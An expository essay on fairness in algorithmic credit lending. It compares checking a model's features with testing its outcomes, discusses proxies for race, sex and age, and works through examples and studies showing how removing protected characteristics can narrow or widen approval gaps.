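Participants said examiners determined what work got done much more than lawsuits did. Financial regulators can inspect a lender's practices on site without waiting for a complaint, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly reacts to complaints. One lawyer said the institution worried more about regulators than about litigation "because we go through fair lending exams all the time".

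Fair lending teams therefore write much of their work for examiners. When a model shows a disparate impact and the firm still wants to launch it, staff often prepare a business justification as a memo, report or set of slides. According to one participant, staff use it to describe the model, list its features and performance, give the test results, and explain whether the team found a less discriminatory alternative and why the firm did or didn't adopt it.

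These documents contain outcome figures, so examiners were looking at outcomes as well as features. Some participants said that regulators also expected lenders to search for alternatives. But the documents are meant to defend a gap, usually by justifying a feature. One engineer cited FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores. Black applicants might have lower scores on average, but a lender could answer that they had also defaulted more often. Another participant, who had been both a regulator and an engineer, said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of the search for alternatives, which is a different aim from finding one.

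One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests, even for models that fair lending law covered. If the features came from ordinary credit records or the application form, the lawyer saw no "real value in doing the statistical testing", partly because "we're not sure what we would change". The lawyer also blamed the unclear law. That complaint has some merit, since a lender that finds a gap between groups may not know whether it has to act.

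The trouble with this argument is that ordinary features can produce large, avoidable gaps. The invented lender used only one feature, length of credit history, and it is a very ordinary one. A firm that never tested that feature's effects would have had no reason to look for the rent records that nearly closed the gap.

Federal examiners had begun to lose interest in outcomes before the effects test was removed. In a memo that Black and colleagues cite, the CFPB said that it would not pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. If examiners drove lenders' fairness testing as much as participants believed, lenders will probably cut back on outcome tests sooner than on feature reviews, which still help them show that they did not intend to discriminate.

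### Convenience and evidence

A check is evidence of fair treatment only if it would probably have given a different result if the treatment had been unfair. By this standard, some of the usual reasons for starting with the features seem stronger than others.

Reviewing features has a practical advantage because staff can do it before anyone has trained a model, when a doubtful feature is easy to drop. But the lender can also test outcomes before launch by running the finished model on past applicants and comparing the approval rates it would have produced. Only the repayment records of newly approved borrowers have to come later. An early feature review also misses later changes, since a list that passes in January will pass again in December even if different people have started applying and the approval gap has doubled.

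Reviewing a feature list also requires no demographic data, which is hard to get outside mortgage lending. But the verdict then cannot depend on how any group fares. Suppose each of the invented lender's two groups had 1,100 applicants with long histories and 900 with short ones. The lender would still reject every applicant with a short history, since only 70% of them would repay and it requires 75%. It would now approve 55% of each group, so the approval gap would fall from 30 points to zero even though the features had not changed. A reviewer could detect the difference by measuring the correlation between history and group, but that requires demographic data.

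A feature check can also give a definite answer, such as whether sex is one of the model's features. By contrast, a lawyer complained to Black and colleagues that regulators had offered no metrics or concrete guidance for testing. But the check is definite only about whether a feature is present. Institutions keep a yellow list because many features don't get a clear yes or no on whether they should be used. An outcome test gives a yes or no just as easily once someone picks a threshold, as users of the four-fifths rule do.

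The case for feature checks is strongest where the law bans a feature outright, because finding that feature on a model's list establishes a violation whatever its effect on approvals. A list with no banned features is weaker evidence, because it rules out the crudest form of disparate treatment but doesn't show why the lender chose the features it did. A lender might require long credit histories to keep group B out, and its list would look the same as that of a lender who chose the requirement in good faith.

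Reviewed features also make rejection letters easier to write, because a feature with an obvious link to credit gives the lender a reason that the applicant can understand. The invented lender in the original example would tell 1,800 people that their credit histories were too short. Every letter would be accurate, and a recipient whose record was wrong could use it to have the record corrected. But no recipient could tell from the letter that the lender had rejected 960 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 360 in group A.

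Reading a list of features is also easier than testing outcomes, which takes demographic estimates, statistical work and often a separate team. A bad result adds to the work, because it leads to an argument with the modelling team about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, a question one participant called "the source of half of my misery in life".

Legal risk may also discourage testing. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that a firm could add to this risk by testing when the law doesn't require it, presumably because a plaintiff might later obtain the results. A written feature review tends to help a lender in court, while a written record of an unexplained gap tends to hurt it. Lenders therefore have a reason to prefer feature reviews regardless of which check is more informative.

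### Asking the public about features

The law mostly treats features as either forbidden or permitted. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted a finer scale, so they built their measure of process fairness, the share of people who accept every feature in a model. They thought people can judge well whether a feature is relevant, reliable, private or a matter of choice, but are bad at predicting how it will affect decisions. For the two variants of the measure, they therefore asked people to suppose that a feature has a particular effect, and used data to check whether it does.

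One version concerns accuracy. As before, $D$ is the set of people asked, $S$ the set of features in the model, and $D_s$ the people who think it fair to use feature $s$. Let $D_s^{\text{acc}}$ be the people who think it fair to use $s$ if it makes the predictions more accurate. The measure is

$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{s \in S} C_s\right|}{|D|}, \quad \text{where } C_s = \begin{cases} D_s^{\text{acc}} & \text{if } s \text{ raises accuracy,} \\ D_s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

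The disparity version has the same form, but for each feature that widens the gap between groups, it replaces $D_s^{\text{acc}}$ with $D_s^{\text{disp}}$, the people who would accept the feature even if it widened that gap. In the earlier example, 60 people in 100 accepted both income and postcode, so the model scored 0.6. Suppose postcode widens the gap in errors between groups and income does not. If only 45 people accept income and would still accept postcode despite the wider gap, the score falls to 0.45.

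Calculating this last score requires data on outcomes by group, to show whether postcode widens the gap. The disparity version is therefore part process audit and part outcome audit, and only the basic version is as convenient as reading a list.

The first survey results date from 2016 and concern crime, not credit. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 American crowd workers about nine features that a model might use to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. The table lists six of these features and the percentage of workers who considered each one fair to use.

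| Feature | With no further information | If it makes the estimate more accurate | If it makes Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Seriousness of the current charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

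Respondents cared about consequences. Support for using race doubled if it improved accuracy, and support for every feature fell if it widened the racial gap. But the ranking of the features stayed the same, and 83% would have used prior offences even if that widened the gap. Like a lender defending credit scores, most respondents were willing to accept unequal results from a feature they thought relevant.

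The same study trained a model on every possible combination of the nine features, 512 in all. The most accurate model was right 68.1% of the time but had a process fairness score of only 0.12. A model using only prior offences scored 0.95 and was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a model with no features. High process fairness therefore meant losing about five percentage points of accuracy.

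Two years later, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 200 workers about the same crime data and about police stops in New York. In both datasets, the models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers attributed this to the features people accepted, which carried little information about race in these data. They warned that the result need not hold where acceptable features correlate with a protected characteristic. Many credit features do, so the result is not a strong general argument for checking features first. Very conservative workers found the features fairer than very liberal ones did, and the liberals reacted more strongly to a wider gap in error rates.

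A third survey looked at the reasons behind such answers. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information, from current charges to school grades, that a computer program might use to help judges decide on bail. Most respondents thought five of the ten were unfair to use. In a pilot, people explained their answers by choosing from eight properties of the information. They cited relevance in 74% of responses. More than 40% mentioned whether the information could be assessed reliably, and a similar share mentioned whether it described a cause of the behaviour the program was meant to predict.

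A person's ratings of all eight properties correctly predicted their verdict on a feature more than 85% of the time. Two of the properties concerned discrimination: whether the feature would lead to worse results for a protected group, and whether membership of such a group caused the feature. Neither made a statistically significant contribution to the predictions.

These answers have the same weakness as a lender's qualitative review, in which staff also ask whether a feature is relevant. A feature can be relevant and reliable but still have very unequal effects. In the survey, people also weighed the eight properties in similar ways and disagreed mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. Better data could settle some of those disagreements, which is a reason to measure a feature's effects before asking anyone whether it is fair.

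### Judging a whole credit model

The crime surveys presented one feature at a time, so the answers were bound to be about features. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, instead let 30 people with no training in AI explore a credit model for nearly two hours each. The model was simple and used 20 features to classify loan applicants in a well-known German dataset as good or bad credit. Participants chose the features that mattered to them for fairness, matched each one with a measure, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

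Twenty-six of the 30 assessed the model's outcomes. The other four reasoned from its features and wanted it to rely on information that showed whether a person could afford the loan. Two of the four also stressed that everyone should go through the same evaluation. Three of the 26 also wanted the model to leave out some features, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone.

The study's design partly explains this lopsided result. The researchers set out to study judgements about outcomes, and all the measures they offered were outcome measures, although participants could invent their own. The four participants who reasoned from features are more notable because the task was focused on outcomes. The researchers also recruited a small, young, local sample through social media and university channels.

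The participants' choice of measures makes process and outcome fairness even harder to separate. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, for 31 of their 128 pairs of feature and measure. In the version that the study used, this measure checks whether a decision stays the same when one feature, such as the applicant's age, changes and the others don't. The researchers classed it as an outcome measure, but it tests whether the model uses the feature. A model that doesn't use an applicant's sex will always pass the test for sex, even if its approval rates for men and women are very unequal. Several participants chose the measure because they wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features, which is also the purpose of a feature review.

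None of the 26 participants chose equal approval rates, the standard behind lenders' adverse impact ratio. They preferred measures that at least partly considered the individual or who would repay, and they would accept only small deviations from them. Those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers would tolerate an average deviation of 3.2%, far less than the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule allows.

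In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to say in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then showed participants the standard outcome measures and helped them turn their ideas into tests of a credit model. Participants had more scope to address process than in the earlier study because they could write rules about features as well as outcomes, and they produced criteria of both kinds.

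One participant wanted to know how often the model gave a good rating to foreign workers who had once paid late but were good risks. In the study's example of a process rule, gender must have no influence and foreign-worker status must count for less than credit history. A list of features isn't enough to check the second requirement, because it concerns the features' weights.

Public ideas of a fair process also go beyond the choice of features. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge automated decisions and found that most dealt with outcomes. Some computer scientists had reduced procedural fairness to which features a model uses, while social scientists usually included other things, such as whether the rules apply consistently and whether someone can reverse a decision. A lender with an unobjectionable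 feature list could still make exceptions for favoured customers and refuse to reconsider mistakes.

Opinions about outcomes can depend on beliefs about process. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction models that were either equally accurate for two racial groups or more accurate for one. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they didn't know how well a model could do for each group separately. When they learned that separate models for each group had also performed unequally, they tended to find it fairer to keep the difference. They were less accepting of the difference if they thought biased or unbalanced data had caused it.

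The scenario was medical, and many participants probably knew some data science, since the researchers recruited them partly through computer science mailing lists and data science groups. Still, if borrowers think the same way, they will want to know what produced an approval gap before they decide whether a lender has been unfair.

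## Does leaving out a protected characteristic stop a model from using it?

Leaving race or sex off a model's feature list guarantees only that the model doesn't receive that information directly. Other features can reveal it, sometimes only in combination. Whether the model then relies on this information depends on how much group membership helps to predict repayment once the model has the applicant's finances, which the feature list doesn't show. There is good evidence that ordinary lending data reveal protected characteristics, but weaker evidence that lending models use that information.

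### Two harmless features

Suppose a lender has 4,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B, and records only whether each person applied on a phone or a computer and whether they applied on a weekday or at the weekend.

| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1,000 people, all in group A | 1,000 people, all in group B |
| Computer | 1,000 people, all in group B | 1,000 people, all in group A |

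Half of each group applied on a phone, and half of each group applied at the weekend. Each feature has zero correlation with group, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would clear both, even though the two together identify every applicant's group.

Now suppose that 90% of group A would repay and 70% of group B. Neither feature predicts repayment alone, since the rate is 80% among phone users, computer users, weekday applicants and weekend applicants. But a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no splits, can divide applicants by device and then by day, producing two cells where 90% repay and two where 70% do. If the lender requires a repayment rate of at least 75%, it will approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B, including 1,400 people who would have repaid. The group-blind model therefore makes the same decisions as a model whose only feature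 is group.

A traditional scorecard couldn't do this, because it gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up. Group A's two cells always have the same combined total as group B's two, so A's cells can't both be above the cutoff while B's are both below it.

In a scorecard, features that are each weakly related to a protected characteristic can together predict it much more accurately than any one of them alone. Suppose twenty features are each present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and are independent of one another within each group. Guessing someone's group from any one feature would be right 60% of the time. Guessing from how many of the twenty the person has would be right about 81% of the time.

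Checking each combination of features separately soon becomes impractical. Forty features make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and checking only the pairs isn't enough, because three features together can reveal whether an applicant belongs to a protected group even when no two of them do. It is easier to train a second model to predict group membership from all the features at once, which can detect such combinations.

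### Age, marital status and race in mortgage files

Lenders defend their models by saying that they leave out protected characteristics. When a man complained in 2019 that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) cites this reply as an example of the reasoning she rejects. She argues in detail against judging lending models by their features, and much of her argument rests on simulations.

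She used about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected unusually detailed information. The around 40 variables include debts relative to income, credit history, self-employment and the terms of the loan. The files also record each applicant's race, sex, age and marital status.

To see how much the other variables give away, Gillis removed a protected characteristic and trained a model to predict it from what remained. She measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve in question plots, for every possible cutoff, the share of people the model correctly places in a category against the share it wrongly places there. The area beneath it has a simple interpretation. For age, which the data record only as above or below the local median, it is

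$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_{\text{older}} > s_{\text{younger}}),$$

the chance that a randomly chosen older applicant gets a higher score $s$ from the age-predicting model than a randomly chosen younger one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, which differs from the percentage of people the model classified correctly. If the two categories of each characteristic were the same size and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.84 would correspond to classifying about 76% of people correctly, and 0.90 to about 82%. The scores therefore still contain a lot of information about characteristics that were left out.

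These results come from real applicants' records, not the simulated part of the study, but the records are from one city and more than thirty years old. Gillis regards the results as a lower bound because most of the variables are traditional and today's online lenders have much more data. She cites research on a furniture website's customers in which details such as their device and operating system predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score. A purchase history could also reveal age. If older people default at a different rate, a model trained on purchases may price by age even though the lender has deleted everyone's date of birth.

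Deleting age can also make it harder to check whether a lender follows Regulation B, which forbids counting an elderly applicant's age against them. When a scorecard includes age, an auditor can read the points assigned to it and see whether the lender complied. If the lender drops age and the model penalises older people through their purchases, the auditor has no age points to check.

### Removing the proxies as well

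To remove proxies for a protected characteristic as well, a lender needs to know which features are proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the definition of a proxy "far from obvious". Its examples of features that people have called proxies for race include income, which lenders can hardly do without.

The Federal Reserve defines a proxy as a feature that predicts repayment only through its link with a protected group. Gillis objects that nobody knows enough about the causes of default to apply a definition like this. Even postcodes probably contain real information about risk, since house prices rise and fall by area. Most features are partly a proxy and partly informative, and she thinks lenders can rarely separate the two.

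In 2019 HUD proposed relying on such checks anyway. A lender accused of disparate impact could have defended its model by going through it "piece-by-piece" and showing that no single factor could have caused the disparity. The phone-and-weekend lender could have rejected every member of group B and still used that defence successfully. HUD dropped the provisions on algorithms from the final rule in 2020.

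Gillis tested proxy removal with a simulated lender. The Boston files don't record who defaulted, so she had to simulate that too. She first used about fifty characteristics, but not race or ethnicity, to model which applications the real lenders had turned down. She then treated people with a high chance of rejection as having a high chance of default, and adjusted the overall level to match a default rate from real loans. Finally, she randomly decided whether each person defaulted, according to their probability. The simulated lender trained a model on 2,000 of these borrowers and applied it to 2,000 others.

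When the lender left out race, the model still predicted higher risk for the typical non-white borrower than for the typical white one. When the lender also left out the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction came simply from using fewer variables, which moves everyone's predicted risk towards the average.

This result shows that a list of the most correlated features doesn't capture all the differences between groups. It is weaker evidence that the model was using race through proxies. The simulated defaults didn't depend directly on race, so a model with all the relevant variables could have predicted them as well as possible without information about race. White and non-white applicants differed in many other ways that affected the defaults, and those differences alone could have produced the gap.

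Removing the ten variables may even have made race more useful for predicting default. If some of them helped determine the defaults, race and any remaining features that reveal it would now partly substitute for the missing information. Deleting proxies that also measure risk can therefore make a model rely more on the proxies that remain.

Gillis also compared how well postcodes and ordinary loan variables predicted whether a borrower was Black. She reports that the loan variables did better, with a curve above the postcode curve at nearly every cutoff. But the text gives the area under the curve as 0.86 for postcodes and 0.79 for the loan variables, and the curve that is higher almost everywhere should have the larger area. The two numbers were most likely swapped, but Gillis's December 2021 draft has them in the same order, so the ranking isn't reliable unless the comparison is rerun.

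Even if 0.79 is the correct figure for the loan variables, they reveal a good deal about race, so the main point still holds. Some of that information may still come from location, because the Boston data include neighbourhood characteristics. She also makes the more striking claim that postcodes, which reviewers tend to remove, reveal less about race than features they tend to keep, but this remains uncertain.

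### Training with the characteristic and then hiding it

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) distinguishes the direct effect of using race in a model from the proxy effect of using features that correlate with race. Deleting race removes only the direct effect. A more sophisticated remedy is meant to remove both by keeping the protected characteristic during training and hiding it when the model makes decisions.

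Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, wherever they live. Group A makes up 80% of the people in the north of a city and 20% of those in the south, and the rest belong to group B. A model that uses location but not group would predict a 12% default rate in the north and 18% in the south, although living in the south has no effect on anyone's risk.

A model that also has group membership can separate the two. Let $x$ be 1 for the south and $g$ be 1 for group B:

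$$\hat{p} = a + bx + cg$$

Training gives $a = 10\%$, $b = 0$ and $c = 10$ points. Without $g$, the weight on $x$ would be $b + c\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in group B's share of residents between the two areas. Here $\delta$ is 0.6, which accounts for the six-point penalty for living in the south. When the lender uses the full model, it enters the same value of $g$ for everyone. With the average value of 0.5, every applicant gets a predicted default rate of 15%, so neither group nor area affects the decision.

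This works only if training gives $g$ the right weight. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tried the method on American mortgage data and German credit data using the lasso, a common technique that penalises large weights and drops many features. The lasso kept the protected characteristic in some versions of the model and dropped it in others, and the weight it gave the characteristic also varied. These versions led to meaningfully different outcomes and gaps between groups, even though the lender would have hidden the characteristic from all of them.

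In the example, a lasso that dropped $g$ and kept $x$ would bring back the full penalty for living in the south. An auditor would see that the lender followed the same procedure in both cases. The problem should be less serious for a small model with few overlapping features and plenty of data, because training can estimate each weight more reliably. Lenders that use machine learning often have hundreds of overlapping features, so for them the procedure alone is poor evidence that the proxy effect is gone.

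### The input accountability test

Feature checks have a strong defence. An automated lender can prove that its model never received an applicant's race, whereas a loan officer who has met the applicant can't prove that race made no difference. The model will also give two people with identical features the same decision, whatever their groups. A lender can value both properties even if they do nothing to narrow the gaps between groups. A feature check can also be more sophisticated than looking for protected characteristics or high correlations with them.

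Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020) propose an input accountability test in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*. They worry that policies aimed at outcomes may encourage illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would reject. Their test draws on employment law and is meant to stop a model from systematically penalising members of protected groups who are otherwise qualified.

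The auditor begins by choosing a legitimate target, which in lending would be creditworthiness. The next step is to split each feature into a part that the target explains and a remainder:

$$x = \alpha + \beta y + e$$

Here $x$ is the feature, $y$ the target and $e$ the remainder. The auditor then tests whether $e$ correlates with group membership. If it does, the feature differs between groups in a way that creditworthiness doesn't explain, and the lender must leave the feature out.

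The lender from the first example, which approved only applicants with long credit histories, illustrates what this test can detect. Across both groups, 61.3% of the people who would repay have long histories, compared with 18.6% of those who would default. Given how many people in each group would repay, about 54.7% of group A and 55.3% of group B should have long histories, but the actual figures are 70% and 40%. The remainder therefore averages 15.3 percentage points above zero in group A and 15.3 below zero in group B, so length of history clearly fails the test.

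The same feature had not counted as a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition. The input accountability test identifies the feature responsible for the problem and doesn't require a separate cutoff for each group. An auditor could run it on data from past applicants before the lender used the new model to make decisions.

This audit is less convenient than reading a list of features, because the auditor needs both group membership and repayment data for the same people. An equal opportunity audit needs the same data. With only one feature, the two audits are nearly the same calculation, since comparing how many repayers in each group have long credit histories is the same as comparing how many the lender would approve.

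Gillis mainly objects that the test is too strict. She doubts that even traditional credit features would pass, and suggests that lenders might have to stop adjusting credit to the individual. The lender in the example would have to stop, because it would lose its only feature. About 85% of all applicants would repay, which is above the 75% it requires, so it would approve everybody and face 590 defaults instead of 110.

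The improved policy from the earlier discussion of the effects test, which also approved people with a good rent record, fails too. If the auditor treats "long history or good rent record" as one feature, the average remainder still differs by 5.8 points between the groups, too much to be due to chance among 4,000 people. An auditor could tolerate small differences but would then have to decide how small, the same difficulty reviewers face with correlations.

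The test can also be too lenient, because it is applied to each feature separately. The phone-and-weekend pair would pass. Neither feature is related to repayment, so the remainder keeps all of the feature's variation, which is also unrelated to group. An auditor could catch the pair by applying the test to the model's final score instead of to each feature, but that would be an outcome audit.

Gillis also criticises an earlier proposal by Bartlett and coauthors, which let lenders use a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic only to the extent that it measured a variable in an economic model of repayment. The model covered debts, borrowing costs, income, wealth and living expenses. She argues that lenders often can't observe these variables directly. They have to infer wealth, for example, from other data, and deciding which data reflect wealth again depends on intuition.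 The model may also be incomplete. Research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people may default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake. If the model leaves out more of what affects repayment for a protected group than for other people, restricting lenders to it could disadvantage that group.

Bartlett and colleagues' newer test relies less on theory because it uses data to determine whether a feature passes. But it requires lenders to drop even income if the part of income unrelated to credit risk correlates with race. Gillis is right that few lenders could apply the test as a ban, though it is much more informative than the red, yellow and green lists as a warning that a feature needs further investigation.

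### Recoverable is not the same as used

Most of this evidence concerns what an auditor could work out from the features. A model trained to predict default, however, combines features in whatever way improves its predictions, so reconstructing someone's race is useful only if race would improve those predictions.

Let $F$ be the applicant's financial features, $G$ the applicant's group and $Y$ repayment, as before. Reconstructing the group from other features has no value for predicting repayment if

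$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid F, G) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid F),$$

that is, if people with the same finances repay at the same rate in both groups. The remaining features could then identify everyone's race perfectly without giving a well-trained model any reason to weight them by race.

Gillis concedes much of this. Sometimes a protected characteristic like race predicts default only because it stands in for something the lender can't observe, such as wealth. A group-blind model will then use other features that indicate wealth, without inferring race. As the data improve, race becomes less useful even to a model that has it. She accepts that recoverability is "arguably" less of a concern in such cases.

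Gillis is more worried about characteristics that themselves help predict default. An older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay a long loan. Relying on public assistance may affect someone's future income, as may race or sex if employers discriminate. American law forbids lenders to price by sex even if doing so would make their predictions more accurate. In these cases better data make the problem worse, because the other features reveal the characteristic more precisely and the characteristic remains useful for prediction. Gillis suggests that a model without the characteristic might eventually be no different from one that has it.

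Her AUCs of 0.84 and 0.90 show that a model could recover age and marital status from mortgage files, but not that a default model would do so, or how much it would change anyone's interest rate. In one of her simulations, a lasso that was given race put weight on it and predicted that white borrowers were less likely to default, even though race had no direct effect on the simulated defaults. A trained model can evidently use race as a shortcut even when better information is available. However, this model didn't have to reconstruct race from other features.

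Data on real loans suggest that a model's reconstruction of protected characteristics from other features can be far from complete. Coots and colleagues built a group-blind model from an online platform's features, and it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. It would not have made these errors if it had fully recovered race and sex. Leaving them out evidently made a difference on that platform, though it seems to have harmed women. The researchers had to infer race and sex, so the size of the errors is uncertain, and the model could still have partly reconstructed these characteristics.

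The absence of such errors wouldn't show whether a model had reconstructed group membership. In the phone-and-weekend example, the predictions are exactly right for both groups because the model has completely reconstructed membership. They would also be right if the groups repaid at the same rate and the model had reconstructed nothing. An auditor who added group membership to the model would find no improvement in its predictions in either case.

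A standard statistical check for discrimination can also miss a model's reconstruction of a protected characteristic. The auditor compares decisions for people of different groups while holding all the lender's risk variables constant. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) points out that if the model doesn't use race directly, this comparison will correctly find that race has no additional effect. For example, people who applied on a phone at the weekend and match on the other risk variables get the same decision, whatever their race. The auditor can detect the reconstruction only by holding constant the features that measure ability to repay and leaving out the device and the day. To do that, the auditor has to judge which features are legitimate, which is also what makes proxies hard to define.

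Because Regulation B now forbids only intentional proxies, it gives lenders little reason to check whether their features act as proxies. A lender that had never tested whether its features predict group membership could truthfully say it didn't know the phone-and-weekend pair was a proxy. If it had run that test and kept using the model after seeing the result, it would find it much harder to deny intent.

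## Does removing features narrow the gaps between groups?

Removing a feature can narrow the gap between two groups, widen it or reverse it. A model that isn't given group membership will underrate a group that repays better than other people with the same features, and overrate one that repays worse. Studies of real loans have found the first pattern for women and the second for Black borrowers.

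Lenders that want smaller gaps therefore can't rely on removing features. They have to try different sets of features, including new ones, and compare the results. The best public record of such a search comes from Upstart, an American lending platform. The search produced a model with a smaller racial gap and a slightly larger prediction error, and the people involved never agreed on whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable.

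### One rule for two groups

The invented lender went wrong because a short credit history meant an 80% chance of repayment in group B and a 60% chance in group A. A group-blind model gives everyone with the same features $x$ the average of the two groups' repayment rates, weighted by each group's share $w$ of those applicants:

$$p(x) = w_A(x)\,p_A(x) + w_B(x)\,p_B(x)$$

Group A makes up a third of the applicants with short histories and group B two thirds, so the score is 73.3%. That is 13.3 points too high for A and 6.7 points too low for B. The smaller a group's share, the more the score reflects the other group. If B made up only a tenth of these applicants, the score would be 62%, which is 18 points too low for B.

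Suppose a second lender adds group membership to the model. The lender can now see that short-history applicants in group B meet its 75% threshold and those in group A don't, so it approves 70% of group A and 100% of group B. Removing group membership would turn a 30-point gap in B's favour into a 30-point gap in A's favour. American law forbids the second lender's model, which also rejects the 360 people in A who would repay but have short histories.

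A third lender stays group-blind and adds rent records. The figures here differ from those in the earlier rent example. Among applicants with short histories, 150 in group A and 900 in group B pay their rent on time. In both groups, 90% of the on-time payers would repay a loan, compared with 50% of the rest. The average repayment rates are still 60% in A and 80% in B. The lender approves the on-time payers and rejects the others.

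The table compares these three lenders with a fourth that deletes length of history and has no features left. It uses an assumed break-even repayment rate of 75%, so one default cancels the profit on three repaid loans. The last row gives profit as a multiple of the profit on one repaid loan.

| | History only | History and group | History and rent | No features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 70% | 70% | 77.5% | 100% |
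| Approved in B | 40% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Approved in A, among those who would repay | 78.7% | 78.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Approved in B, among those who would repay | 44.2% | 100% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Defaults | 110 | 350 | 215 | 590 |
| Profit | 1,760 | 2,000 | 2,390 | 1,640 |

With rent records, the ratio between the groups' approval rates is 0.91, and group A's rate is now slightly lower. The lender also earns more than the lender that knows everyone's group but not their rent records, because rent separates good risks from bad ones within each group. Once the lender has an applicant's rent record, knowing their group doesn't help it predict repayment any better.

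Deleting length of history closes the gap, but the lender then approves everyone and earns the lowest profit of the four. If the lender required a repayment rate of 90%, it would approve nobody after the same deletion, and the gap would again be zero.

### Leaving out gender

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested the effect of deleting gender from data on real borrowers. They used a public dataset from an online lender in a country that lets lenders collect and use gender. The dataset covers more than 300,000 borrowers, according to *AI Bias*, the Smith School of Business's summary of the study.

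Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022) describes ordinary statistical and machine learning models trained under three sets of rules. The first let lenders collect gender and use it as a feature, as Singapore does. The second let them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, which is roughly the European position. The third banned both, like the American rules for most loans other than mortgages.

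The ban on both substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. In one simulation, letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. These cuts are relative, so a lender that had rejected 10% of women would reject 5 to 7%.

Women in these data were more creditworthy than men but made up a minority of borrowers, as Kelley explains in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*. Like a small group B, they received scores that mostly reflected how men repaid. Men also tended to look better on heavily weighted features, such as work experience.

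In the machine learning models, deleting gender also changed how training built and selected the other features. Some features helped predict repayment only in combination with gender, so they dropped out too. The deletion therefore changed much more of the model than the one column a reviewer would see removed.

Kelley and colleagues removed some of the discrimination without giving the model gender as a feature. They rebalanced the training data, either by repeating women's records or by discarding some of the men's, and in another test they used gender only to choose the model's settings. Each method reduced discrimination, with varying losses in accuracy and profit. Estimating applicants' gender reduced it further, with a negligible effect on accuracy and slightly more profit. However, an American lender that used such an estimate as a feature would be using a proxy for a protected characteristic.

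### Leaving out race

Deleting race seems to widen the gaps between groups, at least on the American platform that Coots and colleagues studied. For *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, they trained one model without race and gender and another with estimates of both. They then predicted how approvals would change if the platform switched to the second model but still treated each level of risk as before.

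Women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points and men's would fall by 0.5. The direction matches Kelley and colleagues' simulation, though the effect looks much smaller. But the approval rate for Black applicants would fall by about 3 points, while the rates for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants would each rise by about 1. Black borrowers' average interest rate would also rise by 0.8 points.

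Leaving out race therefore improves Black applicants' position relative to white applicants by about four points on this platform. The exact size is uncertain because the estimate depends on inferred race and on a simple formula linking risk scores to approvals. The direction is more reliable because Black borrowers defaulted more often than the group-blind model predicted. Leaving out protected characteristics seems to help one protected group and hurt another at the same lender.

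Hurlin and colleagues report a more encouraging result for removing features. They tested credit models for gender differences in a database of retail borrowers. Models that used gender failed, but most models without it passed, whichever fairness measure the researchers applied. Some highly non-linear models still failed, and the result depended strongly on the settings chosen before training. A model passes if the test finds no statistically reliable difference, but in a small sample the test can miss a sizeable one.

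They also found that a lender could make a failing model pass, while keeping its overall predictive performance, by giving every applicant the same value for a single feature. Unlike in ordinary deletion, the lender doesn't retrain the model afterwards, so the model can't learn to use other features in place of that one. Some of the features responsible had only weak correlations with gender and default, so a reviewer looking for strong correlations would have missed them.

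### More information can widen a gap

Rent records helped group B because the lender had been underrating its members. But more information can just as easily hurt a group that the model has been overrating.

Suppose 1,000 applicants in each group have short credit histories, and 80% of those in A and 70% of those in B would repay. Overall, 75% would repay, so a lender that requires a 75% chance of repayment approves them all. The lender then buys rent records and finds that 750 people in A and 500 in B pay on time. As before, 90% of on-time payers and 50% of the others repay their loans, in both groups. The lender now approves 75% of A and 50% of B. Its predictions are more accurate, and on-time payers repay at the same rate in both groups, but the gap in approval rates has grown from zero to 25 points.

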